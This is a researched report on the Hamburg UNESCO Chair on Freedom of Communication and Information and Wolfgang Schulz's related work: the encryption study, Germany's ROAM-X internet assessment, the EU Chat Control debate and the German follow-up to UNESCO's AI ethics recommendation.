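# The UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information in Hamburg

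## The Chair, its holder and the German Commission for UNESCO

The UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information is a research and teaching project in Hamburg. The University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) run it in partnership with UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture. Wolfgang Schulz, a professor of media law who also directs the HBI, holds the Chair. Since 2013 he has also chaired the committee on communication and information at the German Commission for UNESCO, which links the German government and civil society with UNESCO. He will give up the committee chairmanship at the end of 2026 but keep the UNESCO Chair. The Chair is based on an agreement between UNESCO and the university, while the German Commission appoints its own committee, so his work in one role is not automatically part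 of the other.

### UNESCO and freedom of expression

UNESCO was founded in November 1945 and is based in Paris. It is the only specialised agency of the United Nations whose constitution commits it to the free flow of ideas by word and image (Hans-Bredow-Institut, 2026). It trains journalists, supports independent media in developing countries and conflict regions, and presses for the investigation of crimes against reporters. In November 2014 it marked the first international day against impunity for such crimes. The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *Jahresbericht 2014*, the German Commission's annual report, records 593 known murders of journalists between 2006 and 2013, of which the authorities had solved fewer than six per cent. Most of the victims were local reporters working on subjects such as corruption and organised crime, not war correspondents. UNESCO budgeted just under 24 million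 dollars for communication in 2014 and 2015, compared with about 83 million for education.

UNESCO also sets standards through conventions, declarations and recommendations. A convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Germany, for example, ratified the 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions in 2007. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity covers related ground, but states do not ratify declarations. Declarations and recommendations, such as the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence, are soft law. States agree to them or UNESCO urges states to follow them, but nobody can enforce them like a treaty. They change little unless ministries, parliaments and regulators choose to act on them, so experts in each country have a good deal of room to influence that choice.

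### What a UNESCO Chair is

UNESCO (2017) defines a Chair as "a project and a team" at a university or research institution, working with UNESCO on a subject that matters to both. The Director-General of UNESCO signs an agreement with the host institution, and the holder leads the resulting project. The Chair is not itself a salaried professorship, as a chair at a German university normally is. UNESCO's *UniTwin Guidelines*, an older set of rules, describe the holder as the academic head of a team of lecturers and researchers from several countries, with postgraduate students attached. They also allow a university to create a Chair by strengthening a programme it already teaches and giving it an international dimension.

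The university initiates the application. In its 2024 call for new Chairs, UNESCO asked institutions to have their country's National Commission validate the application. UNESCO (2022) judges applicants on their expertise and publications, their ability to work with other universities and exchange students, and whether they have adequate funding or a plan for finding it. The Hamburg Chair's money therefore probably comes from the university, the HBI and outside sponsors, with UNESCO contributing recognition and contacts. The status is not permanent, since UNESCO (2022) requires the host to request a renewal of the agreement.

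The agreement allows the holder to run a project under the UNESCO Chair title and to take part in the worldwide network of Chairs, but it does not make the holder a UNESCO official. Schulz writes legal opinions as a scholar, and his research becomes UNESCO policy only if UNESCO's own bodies adopt it.

The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *Gemeinsam für den Wandel*, a brochure from shortly after the programme's thirtieth anniversary in 2022, reports more than 900 UNESCO Chairs worldwide and 16 in Germany. In it, Maria Böhmer, then the Commission's president, describes the Chairs as decentralised think tanks for UNESCO and the Commission. A seventeenth German Chair, also in Hamburg but unconnected with media law, followed in March 2024. According to Universität Hamburg's *Neuer UNESCO-Lehrstuhl in Hamburg* (2024), the geographer Beate Ratter leads it and it deals with climate research and resilience.

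### Schulz and the Hamburg Chair

The HBI studies how media change and how this affects public communication, combining law with communication research and other disciplines. Schulz studied law and journalism in Hamburg and has sat on the institute's board of directors since 2001. His salaried post is a professorship in media law and public law, which he has held since November 2011. It is a joint appointment of the university and the HBI, and its focus is research at the institute. His staff profile, the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, also lists a directorship at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin and his role as chair of a Council of Europe committee on internet intermediaries in 2016 and 2017.

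Orbicom, an international network of UNESCO Chairs in communication, gives the fullest description of the Chair's purpose in *UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information* (2023). According to Orbicom, the university and the HBI made a research cooperation agreement for the Chair, and the plan was to turn the institute's existing contacts in the Asia-Pacific region into a closer network. The work was to consist of research workshops, support for early-career researchers, and knowledge transfer to emerging and developing countries, with the results documented in academic publications.

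Orbicom lists three outside partners: the National Law University in Delhi, the law faculty of the University of Haifa, and the Bangkok office of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. Haifa is an odd fit for an Asia-Pacific network, and UNESCO groups Israel with Europe and North America. The partnerships therefore probably followed the institute's existing contacts more than any regional plan.

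Sources differ on when the Chair began. UNESCO (2025) lists it in its register as number 2013DE1033, established in 2013, and Orbicom dates the first exchanges between Hamburg, Delhi and Haifa to October 2013. But the Hans-Bredow-Institut writes that Schulz has held the Chair since 2014. Both dates could be right if UNESCO established the Chair late in 2013 and Schulz formally took it up some months later, but that is a guess. 2013 is the better date for the Chair itself.

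As of April 2025, UNESCO's register listed Uwe Hasebrink as chairholder, not Schulz. The title page of the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Forschungsbericht 2013/2014* (2014) confirms that the two were fellow directors of the HBI when the Chair was new. Orbicom puts both names under the heading "Chair Holder" but states in its text that Schulz heads the project. The University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz* and the HBI both give the UNESCO title to Schulz. Most likely UNESCO has kept an entry from the Chair's early days, or the two directors once shared the role on paper. Either way, the evidence that Schulz holds the Chair today is strong. The register also shows that UNESCO still recognised the Chair in 2025, though it gives no renewal dates.

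### What the Chair has done

The best source with dates is HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, a profile page with a long list of his talks and events. The table shows the entries that involve the partners in Delhi and Haifa or mention the Chair, plus one early symposium in India. The last column matters because Schulz organises events for several institutions at once.

| Date | Place | Event | Do the organisers mention the Chair? |
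| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 January 2014 | New Delhi | Symposium on the internet and human rights in India, with Schulz on a panel | No |
| 14–21 March 2017 | New Delhi | Summer school on hate speech | No |
| 11–18 March 2018 | New Delhi | Summer school on human rights in cybersecurity | Yes, in the HBI's announcement |
| 28–30 November 2018 | Haifa | Workshop for young scholars on the ethics and law of AI | No |
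| 25–29 March 2019 | New Delhi | Sessions on law, the internet and democracy | No |
| 20–26 March 2023 | New Delhi | Summer school on platform governance | Yes |
| 21–28 April 2024 | New Delhi | Summer school on platform regulation and democracies | Yes |
| 29 April 2024 | New York | Event on online freedom in Europe and America, at the German consulate | Yes |

The Delhi summer school is clearly the core of this work. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at the National Law University, hosts it, and the Institute for Technology & Society of Rio de Janeiro has joined in several times. In 2018 Schulz gave an introduction to German cybersecurity law and a session on jurisdiction online. In 2019 he discussed whether other countries should copy Germany's Network Enforcement Act, a law on unlawful content in social networks. The 2024 course brought students and lecturers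 from Germany, India and Brazil together for a week of lectures and excursions, and participants presented their own research topics. This fits the mandate fairly well, because early-career researchers learn alongside people from two large emerging countries.

It is much harder to say what the Chair itself contributed. *Platform Regulation and Democracies*, the Hans-Bredow-Institut's announcement of the 2024 course, lists the university's law faculty with five other organisers and puts the Chair in brackets after the faculty, almost as another name for it. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, sponsored the course. The institute's *International Summer School “Embedding Human Rights in Cybersecurity”* mentions collaboration with the Chair on the 2018 course, but HIIG's entry for the same week omits the Chair. The institute and the faculty might well have run these courses without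 any UNESCO title.

The Chair does have a link with Haifa, but most of the documented exchanges took place through the Network of Centers, a worldwide association of internet research institutes. HIIG lists the 2018 workshop under the association's European hub. Earlier that year, the researcher Amélie Heldt spent two weeks at Haifa's Center for Cyber Law and Policy, and HIIG's *Network of Centers* (2018) attributes her stay to the association's desk-swap programme. HIIG lists no events with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in Bangkok.

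The record also has long gaps. The only account of the October 2013 exchanges is a single sentence from Orbicom, which gives no programme or number of participants. HIIG lists no Delhi course between 2019 and 2023 and none after April 2024, although it lists other appearances by Schulz in 2025. Publications are the weakest part of the record, although the founders wanted them to document the whole effort. HIIG's bibliography for Schulz contains dozens of titles, none of them attributed to the Chair. It includes a study of encryption that he edited with Joris van Hoboken for UNESCO in 2016, but that does not make the study a publication of the Chair.

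### The German Commission and its Expert Committee

UNESCO is the only UN organisation whose constitution provides for national commissions to help carry out its programme, and there were 199 of them in 2014. The German one, the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission, began work in May 1950, a year before West Germany joined UNESCO. It is a registered association with up to 114 members, including representatives of the federal parliament and government, the ministries of the German states, and civil society institutions. It advises the government, parliament and other responsible authorities on all matters arising from Germany's membership of UNESCO, and promotes UNESCO's aims and programmes in Germany. It brings in outside experts, but it is not an independent critic of the state, because state representatives are among its members and the Foreign Office funds it.

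The Commission relies on specialists for each field. The Expert Committee on Communication and Information (Fachausschuss) advises it on freedom of communication and information and follows how Germany carries out UNESCO's programme in that field. The Commission's board appoints the committee's members for three-year terms. Under Schulz, the committee has discussed the Network Enforcement Act and the reform and financing of public broadcasting. Its members regularly meet people from politics, business, the media and civil society.

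The committee cannot make decisions for the government. It advises the Commission, which can pass the advice on, and the committee's chair sits on the Commission's board. UNESCO's member states had asked for a large study of the internet, covering access to information, freedom of expression, privacy and ethics, and UNESCO held two open online consultations while drafting it. In 2014 the committee, which met in Berlin in June and in Frankfurt in October, submitted a paper with expert advice and examples of good practice. It also wrote a contribution on information technology and development that year for the Commission's general assembly. The assembly adopted a memorandum, prepared through the expert committees, with recommendations for the UN negotiations on new development goals.

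Anyone could take part in the online consultations, so the committee's advantage was its standing and expertise. The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission reported that the committee had sent its paper but did not say whether UNESCO changed the draft in response.

Schulz joined the committee in 2006, well before the Chair existed. He was deputy chair from 2011 to 2013 and has been chair since 2013. He led his last meeting as chair on 19 November 2026 at the HBI, where the members discussed the regulation of AI information systems and the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law to protect the independence of the media. Under the Commission's conventions, he steps down as chair when the current term of appointment (2024 to 2026) ends. Julia Pohle, deputy director of the Centre Marc Bloch, a Franco-German research centre in Berlin, takes over on 1 January 2027, and Schulz remains an ordinary member. According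 to his HBI profile, he sat on the Commission's board because he chaired the committee, so that seat presumably also goes to Pohle.

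## Two studies of the internet: encryption and the state of the internet in Germany

Schulz has worked on two large studies of the internet that UNESCO published. He wrote the 83-page *Human rights and encryption* (2016) with Joris van Hoboken of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. He and his HBI colleague Matthias Kettemann led *Bewertung der Internet-Entwicklung in Deutschland* (2021), an assessment of the internet in Germany. Neither study appears to be a product of the Chair. The speakers' list for the 2016 launch gives Schulz's affiliation as the HBI, and the team biographies in the German assessment mention his directorships and professorship but not the Chair.

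### How the encryption study came about

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. UNESCO took up the subject after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed mass surveillance of the internet in 2013. Its member states disagreed about whether UNESCO should deal with privacy. They ordered the broad internet study to which the German Expert Committee sent its paper in 2014. Participants at a conference on that study then agreed that encryption and anonymity can help protect privacy and free expression, and the member states adopted the conference document.

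UNESCO took this as its mandate for a study of encryption. The Internet Governance Forum's *Encryption and Safety of Journalists in Digital Age* (2016), the transcript of the study's launch at a UN conference in Mexico, records how UNESCO commissioned it. The German Foreign Office provided the money, UNESCO put out a public call for researchers, and Schulz and van Hoboken bid successfully. Germany's ambassador for cyber policy told the audience that the project fitted UNESCO's mandate and the UN's long tradition of paying special attention to journalists.

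### What encryption protects

According to the study's recommendations, quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *UNESCO Report Backs Right To Encryption In ‘Golden Age Of Surveillance’* (2016), encryption can protect the confidentiality, privacy, authenticity, availability, integrity and anonymity of communication. For example, it can keep a message secret and let the recipient check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. But encryption doesn't guarantee all of these protections. An encrypted email still reveals its subject line and metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, which may be enough to expose a journalist's source.

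Where encryption happens also matters. A user can encrypt a phone, but the message then passes through networks and data stores that companies control. Schulz therefore argued at the launch that a policy of telling users to encrypt leaves much of the problem unsolved.

Schulz and van Hoboken base their legal argument on Article 19, the guarantee of free expression in the UN's main human rights texts. They say it covers the steps speakers take to protect themselves as well as the speech itself. On this view, a reporter who encrypts a conversation with a source is exercising the right even if she never publishes anything. Schulz thought this more or less obvious, but said that some constitutions leave it unclear and that there are hardly any precedents.

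He expected more resistance to the claim about companies. Most people can only communicate privately online through a messaging service or an email provider, so the study counts the use of such intermediaries as part of free expression. It also says the companies themselves can claim human rights, but only when they act as "privacy intermediaries" by shielding their users' communication.

Surveillance also has a chilling effect, because people say less when they think someone may be listening. In *Encryption and Safety of Journalists in the Digital Age*, UNESCO's report on the launch, Hu (2016) summarises Schulz's conclusion that free speech and privacy do not conflict where encryption is concerned.

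### When a state may restrict it

Schulz warned against simply calling encryption a human right, since states may limit both free expression and privacy for legitimate reasons if the limits are proportionate. According to the study, governments should consider the effect on everyone who trusts a service, the particular harm to groups such as journalists and minorities, and how certain the danger is. A theoretical risk will rarely justify a specific limit, and a law that makes using encryption a crime in itself is very hard to defend.

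The study also objects to the informal deals some governments make with companies to leave a back door, a deliberate way around the encryption. Cooperation between state and industry can hide who made the decision, though Schulz did not think it was bad in itself. He wanted a rule requiring the state to decide openly. Without one, users would struggle to challenge an interference with their rights, because the government and the company could each blame the other.

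The country cases in UNESCO's study include Germany, the United States, India and Brazil, and cover both laws that promote encryption and laws that restrict it. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, said at the launch that the United States had moved in both directions. In the 1990s its government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given a third party a key to private communications. Cryptographers objected, 50,000 people signed a petition, and the government withdrew the plan. But Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to wiretaps.

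A speaker from a Pakistani non-profit gave a harsher example. A new cybercrime law there let investigators get around strong encryption by demanding a suspect's passwords and encryption keys without a warrant. They only had to notify a court within 24 hours.

*Human rights and encryption* (Schulz and van Hoboken, 2016) recommends that governments build human rights into their encryption policy, disclose their arrangements with industry, and collect better evidence on what vulnerable users need. It calls for technology that makes encryption as convenient as possible, with special protection for journalists, women and girls, and minorities. It also calls for "encryption literacy" and criticises the lack of attention to gender in the debate. In its notes for the launch, UNESCO (2016) gave a reason to consider gender: women journalists often receive rape and death threats that include personal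 details.

### The case for police access

Janis Karklins, then vice-president of the UN Human Rights Council, argued the government's side at the launch. He said that people expect the state to keep them safe and ask why it failed when someone kills concertgoers. He also objected to speakers who equated governments with criminals. Rotenberg reported that the FBI director had told him about 500 phones that investigators could not open.

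The study's legal answer allows limits on encryption, but the government has to demonstrate a concrete danger and take into account the harm to other users. A member of the Internet Architecture Board, a group of engineers who oversee internet standards, gave a technical answer. The speaker said engineers do not know how to build a system that the police can break into but others cannot, so any weakness built in for the police is there for everyone.

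In reply, Rotenberg also told the audience that thieves steal about three million phones a year in the United States, and that strong encryption keeps them from reading the contents. This comparison is less conclusive than he suggested, since one phone from a murder case may matter more than thousands of stolen ones. The engineers' argument against built-in weaknesses is stronger because it holds whatever the government's intentions are, but it does not rule out a court-approved search of a single seized phone.

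The study was advisory, and governments were cautious about the subject. In the same year, Germany and Brazil tried and failed to add a passage on encryption to a UN General Assembly resolution on privacy. The German ambassador blamed bad drafting but said that not everyone at the UN was happy to see the issue raised.

### The European dispute over private messages

The European Union is now debating much the same questions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online, which critics call "Chat Control" because it would have extended to scanning encrypted messages. The European Parliament settled its negotiating position in November 2023. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, says that their governments agreed on most of their own position in November 2025 and that talks between the institutions began that December.

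The governments had by then dropped compulsory scanning, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* explains. According to *Chat Control is in the final stretch*, by the digital rights network EDRi, the governments favoured a permanent scheme that lets companies scan voluntarily, while Parliament would accept compulsory scanning only on reasonable suspicion of a crime.

The EU's Chat Control text provisionally excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Voluntary scanning of other messages continues under a temporary regulation, which also excludes end-to-end encrypted communication. The previous temporary rules lapsed after 3 April 2026 because Parliament had rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, but the new regulation made scanning lawful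 again in July, until 3 April 2028.

The remaining dispute is over how far voluntary scanning may go. The digest's longer Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), draws on a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let companies look for known abuse images, new images and grooming, meaning adults approaching children for sex. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with prior approval. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. On 2 December, six days before the talks were due to end, Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open.

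Parliament's position is closer to the test that Schulz and van Hoboken proposed, because it ties a search to a particular suspect. Their worry about blurred responsibility applies only in part, because companies would decide whether to scan, but under a published law that people can challenge in court, which is better than a private deal.

### How the HBI assessed the internet in Germany

The German assessment uses the ROAM-X indicators, UNESCO's measures of a country's internet. The first four letters stand for rights, openness, accessibility and multistakeholder participation, in which companies, researchers and civil society share in decisions with the state. The X covers cross-cutting issues such as gender, children, sustainability and security. UNESCO's member states endorsed the four principles in 2015, and in November 2018 the council of its communication programme approved the indicators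 for voluntary use. Germany was the fifth country to publish an assessment, after Brazil, Benin, Senegal and Kenya.

Each category breaks down into themes, each theme into questions, and each question has one or more indicators that supply the evidence. The full set has 303 indicators. The HBI used the 109 core indicators, which UNESCO selected for countries with limited time and money, and 21 contextual ones on matters such as income and population.

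A team of ten worked mostly from official statistics, legal texts and published research. Hans-Bredow-Institut's *The State of the Internet in Germany. First Findings* refers to some primary surveys, but the final report states that the team did hardly any. Where there was no published data, the researchers asked public and private bodies. The study is therefore mainly a review of existing knowledge and has the same gaps as German statistics.

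Internet use by employment status shows how the method works. Among employed people, 96 per cent used the internet, compared with only 68 per cent of people without work. The team treated this gap as a problem of equal access and recommended that the government design measures to close it. It also called for support for low-income households and asked engineers to develop cheap forms of access for people with irregular careers.

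The main recommendation is sensible but vague, because it sets no target or deadline and does not say what the measures should be. Work may not be the only cause of the gap, since only about 60 per cent of people with little education were online and non-users tended to be older. Some of the nearby figures also look wrong. The report puts internet use at 40 per cent in the poorest households and about 66 per cent in those with at least 2,460 euros a month, which seems inconsistent with its national figure of 91 per cent or more.

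### Findings and recommendations

The overall verdict was that the internet in Germany was in good condition. The table gives a central finding and recommendation for each category.

| Category | Finding | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rights | Courts and authorities protect rights online, but enforcing them against private platforms is difficult | Require a human rights impact assessment for new digital laws |
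| Openness | Germany is in the top ten of an international index of digital readiness, but lacks good figures on access for disabled people | Collect those figures; use more open-source software and open teaching materials |
| Accessibility | Broadband lags well behind other countries, especially in rural areas, small towns and the east | Create a legal right to fast internet by 2025 |
| Multistakeholder participation | The government supports it, but consults unsystematically and often sets short deadlines | Give outside groups enough time and let them check results |
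| Cross-cutting issues | Women hold too few senior digital posts, and data on online abuse are poor | Collect better data; appoint more specialised prosecutors |

The team was most critical of the Network Enforcement Act, in which it saw serious problems under EU law and the German constitution. It also noted that countries with a weaker rule of law had copied the act. Parliament amended the act twice in 2020, although the evaluation of the original version only arrived that June. The proposed impact assessment would make lawmakers consider such effects in advance, including the example a German law sets abroad.

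The clearest gap in the evidence was on online abuse. In one survey the report cites, 47 per cent of adults said hate speech made them join online discussions less often. But the researchers found few German figures on which groups of women suffer most, and relied partly on international studies. Many of their recommendations are therefore requests for more data, including on migrants and people who are not online.

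The report covers AI only briefly. It recommends that the state consider the work of Germany's Data Ethics Commission before using AI for official tasks, and that lawmakers make algorithmic systems as free of discrimination as possible. It also favours regular updates of the national AI strategy and encourages civil society to explore AI for the common good. These recommendations date from 2020, before chatbots were widely used. Kettemann later returned to the subject in a study of UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation.

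### Overlapping roles

Schulz was involved at almost every stage. The Expert Committee he chaired had helped develop the indicators. In autumn 2019 it organised a workshop whose participants recommended using them in Germany and other EU countries. In June 2020 the German Commission chose his institute to carry out the assessment, and he and Kettemann then led the team.

This does not show that anyone acted improperly. The HBI was an obvious candidate, and the recommendation came from the workshop's participants, not from Schulz alone. But the encryption study had gone through a public call, while the German report mentions no tender for the assessment and does not explain who at the Commission made the choice or whether Schulz stood aside. The report also gives 15 May as the start of the institute's research, some weeks before the selection. The work may have begun on an informal understanding,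 or one of the dates may be wrong.

Two people researched each finding and tested its plausibility. The team listed its sources and rechecked the online ones in October 2020. A project panel with members from government, business and civil society helped develop the recommendations, and a wider group discussed them at a validation workshop on 5 November. UNESCO coordinated the project and had an international technical adviser.

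The panel's weakness was that the Foreign Office chaired it, even though many of the recommendations concern the government. The report's criticism of broadband and the Network Enforcement Act suggests that the ministry's role did not soften it. Still, these checks apply only to the quality of the work, not to the choice of the institute.

### What happened afterwards

The results were presented to the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda in June 2021. Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, writes in the report's foreword that the presentation laid the basis for the next steps in Germany's digital strategy. He also credits the project panel with improving cooperation between groups. But UNESCO had an interest in the success of its own indicators, and Jelassi names no law, budget or programme that changed as a result.

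Any later progress would be hard to attribute to the assessment. For example, the report backed a right to fast internet that the governing parties had already promised in their 2018 coalition agreement. Jelassi himself wrote that somebody would have to measure the effects later.

A second assessment would be the natural way to do that, and UNESCO encourages countries to update their results. Germany does not appear to have done so by December 2026. UNESCO revised the indicators in 2024, so if Germany uses the new set, some results may not be comparable with those of 2020.

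## Applying UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation in Germany

The German internet assessment dealt with AI only in passing, but on 23 November 2021 all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The German Commission then ordered a study of what this would mean for Germany. In *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), Kettemann compared the recommendation with other international rules, looked for gaps in German policy and made eight proposals.

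The study's link to the Chair is indirect. Kettemann was a professor in Innsbruck and led a research programme at the HBI. The imprint credits two assistants from Innsbruck and four junior researchers from the HBI. It does not credit Schulz or the Chair, and no other source records either as contributing to the study.

### What the states agreed

A group of experts wrote the first draft in 2020, while governments, researchers and civil society sent in views. According to UNESCO, the states then spent about 100 hours in 2021 going through the second draft word by word, and human rights were especially controversial. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022) records Lutz Möller of the German Commission later saying that China had tried to block the text at the last minute. China joined the consensus in the end.

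The Recommendation is based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Ten principles, including privacy, human oversight and transparency, make these values more specific. It also sets out tasks for governments in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy, and health.

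The recommendation is soft law, but governments have to report on their progress after four years. Kettemann told the Bundestag that states could gradually turn its duties into customary law by repeatedly referring to the text. For that to happen, states would also have to follow the duties in practice and regard them as legally binding.

The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the negotiations only as an observer. It rejoined in July 2023, but announced two years later that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. The legal effect is small, but the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, will then have no duty to report, and UNESCO will have to rely more on the companies' goodwill. In February 2024 a senior UNESCO official said that major technology companies had committed to following the Recommendation.

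### Germany's report to UNESCO

Germany sent its first report in February 2025. The federal government and the states jointly answered a UNESCO questionnaire, and the German Commission coordinated the work. They wrote that Germany had no central AI ethics commission, and pointed instead to the German Ethics Council, university committees, ministry programmes and the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

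UNESCO offers governments two tools for applying the recommendation: a Readiness Assessment of the whole country and an Ethical Impact Assessment for AI systems. Germany had used neither and answered "No" when asked whether it was interested in doing so with UNESCO's help. It explained that the Commission had ordered Kettemann's study instead of a Readiness Assessment.

The study was quicker but narrower, covering five of the eleven areas and relying mainly on published documents. The Philippines, by contrast, held round tables with people working on AI to prepare its Readiness Assessment, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a seminar that the German Commission co-hosted.

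Germany's most direct use of the Recommendation has been abroad. FAIR Forward, a German development programme, used it to design a method for finding and reducing the risks of AI projects, and tested the method in six partner countries. But the programme is older than the Recommendation, as are several other measures in the report, so the report shows more clearly where German policy matches the Recommendation than what the Recommendation changed.

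### Comparison with other rules

By mid-2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had counted 173 sets of AI ethics rules, so Kettemann first asked what UNESCO's text added. The table shows the status of each text at the time he was writing.

| Text | Status | Kettemann's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Soft law, 46 states involved | Sensible principles, but abstract and focused on business |
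| Council of Europe study, 2020 | Expert study proposing a binding instrument | Valuable on human rights, but not a text that states had negotiated |
| Draft EU AI Act, April 2021 | Proposal for a binding law | Ambitious, but too few ways for affected people to complain |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Soft law, 193 states | Broadest in subject and reach, with concrete tasks for governments |

UNESCO's recommendation has the advantage of breadth. Kettemann points out that it addresses culture, gender, the environment and poorer countries, which the other texts largely neglected. But states can agree on a broad text more easily when it isn't binding, and he admits that even the detailed chapter on gender stays on the surface. He also concludes that states have an "obligation under international law" to carry out the recommendation, which is too strong a claim for soft law.

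### Findings in five policy areas

Kettemann writes that German and EU policy had largely taken up the basic demand for impact assessment, but that German lawmakers had a lot of catching up to do. The first statement may refer to plans and the second to law. Two German expert commissions had called for impact assessments, but Germany had no clear legal framework for them, partly because it was waiting for the EU. He suggested that the Bundestag's technology assessment office could take on the task. He also found that only UNESCO had concrete plans for research into how AI affects poverty.

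On governance, public bodies were still only planning to assess their own use of AI. Germany relied heavily on technical standards, and the people affected by AI rarely have access to the committees that write them. Kettemann feared that industry would dominate, and proposed testing ways to give affected people a say, similar to the say German employees have at work.

Germany was doing better on **data**. It had an open data portal and was helping to build GAIA-X, a shared data infrastructure. But companies whose business depended on data were reluctant to share it. Kettemann called for both more sharing by these companies and stronger protection for personal data, but said little about how to reconcile the two.

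In development policy, programmes such as FAIR Forward already existed. However, government strategies hardly mentioned private companies as partners, and outside organisations usually started the projects in poorer countries. Kettemann wanted researchers from those countries to have a larger role.

He found some of the widest gaps on gender. The word appears once in the government's 2018 AI strategy, and the ministry responsible for women's policy was not involved from the start. Only 16 per cent of AI specialists in Germany were women, compared with 22 per cent worldwide, and women in the field earned 25 per cent less on average. These figures come from a 2018 article, and it is unclear from the study whether the pay gap compares people in similar jobs.

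### Communication and information

Policy area 9 is closest to the Chair's subject, but it is not among the five selected. Kettemann does not explain why these five were chosen, and the Commission may have chosen them.

Under this part of the Recommendation, states should use AI to improve access to information, including for journalists and researchers. They should also make sure that companies respect free expression when AI produces, removes or selects content. Users should see a range of viewpoints, learn why a company removed their post, and be able to appeal. States should teach people how recommendation systems work, and give the media the rights and resources to report on AI's benefits and harms.

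The demand for a range of viewpoints is the hardest to carry out, because a state that requires it has to influence how companies select content and may end up restricting the freedom it wants to protect. German media law already partly addressed the other, simpler demands when Kettemann wrote. His governance chapter mentions the law's rules on labelling social bots (automated accounts) and on the transparency of recommendation systems.

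Germany's 2025 report does not fill the gap. It lists the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but none of the questionnaire's six sections is about the media or free expression.

### The Bundestag session

On 28 September 2022, Kettemann and three representatives of the German Commission presented the Recommendation to the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs. The committee also received the eight proposals in a short version of the study, the Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

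Kettemann's main request was a public register of the AI systems that government uses or plans to use. He wanted it to be easy for citizens to understand and to help people spot dangers early. He thought the register then under discussion lacked detail, and wanted it to include every socially relevant use that affects civil rights beyond a certain degree. The Bundestag's minutes do not record where he would set that threshold. Without a clear threshold, an authority could keep a system off the register by judging its effects to be minor.

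Nicolas Zippelius of the Christian Democrats asked how to balance openness to innovation with the interests of society. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP raised the same tension over the EU's AI Act, with jobs and prosperity in mind. Kettemann replied that the two goals did not really conflict and that only people acting in bad faith claimed they did. That was unfair to the questioners, and he had just undermined it by saying that the draft Act defined AI too broadly and would burden medium-sized firms whose products merely contained some algorithms.

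Joana Cotar of the far-right AfD objected to the call for more diverse development teams. She argued that companies should choose their own staff and that the industry was already working on the problem. Kettemann agreed that firms need this freedom but said they sometimes need a push and that diverse companies get better results. Möller added that the Recommendation is addressed to states, not directly to companies.

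Cotar also asked why Germany had so few women in AI despite its many programmes to attract them. Neither man really answered the question. Möller said only that Germany was more aware of the issue than some other countries.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party brought up the racist and sexist stereotypes in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images that developers use to train AI. Kettemann suggested buying smaller datasets, checking them and generating artificial training data from them, though he acknowledged that this also has problems. The committee took note of the presentation and made no other decision.

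### The eight proposals and the law in late 2026

At the session, Kettemann ruled out major changes to the draft AI Act for political reasons, but the final version added an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, a right to an explanation, and rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

The table compares his proposals with law and policy, though not every provision applies yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

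| Proposal | Law and policy |
| --- | --- |
| Align all decisions on AI with human rights | Partly: the AI Act bans some practices and regulates high-risk systems |
| Apply safeguards over a system's whole life | Yes for high-risk systems |
| Open AI data to researchers and selected civil society groups | Partly: public funding and EU rules encourage sharing, but there is no general right to companies' AI data |
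| Promote diversity and document training data | Partly: developers must check high-risk systems' data for bias, but team diversity is voluntary |
| Put AI under public oversight | Partly: see the example below |
| Help poorer countries build AI capacity | Through development programmes, not a legal duty |
| Use AI for the UN's sustainable development goals | Partly: makers of general-purpose models must document energy use, and Germany funds environmental projects |
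| Include civil society in setting standards | Partly: the Act calls for balanced participation |

These matches are not evidence of the study's influence. The European Commission published its draft seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and many other groups lobbied for stronger rights.

### An impact assessment in practice

Kettemann's fifth proposal, on public oversight, is the most specific. It combines ethical impact assessments with a right for users to obtain "transparency records" of what a system did. These measures could apply, for example, if a city wanted to use AI to decide who qualifies for housing benefit.

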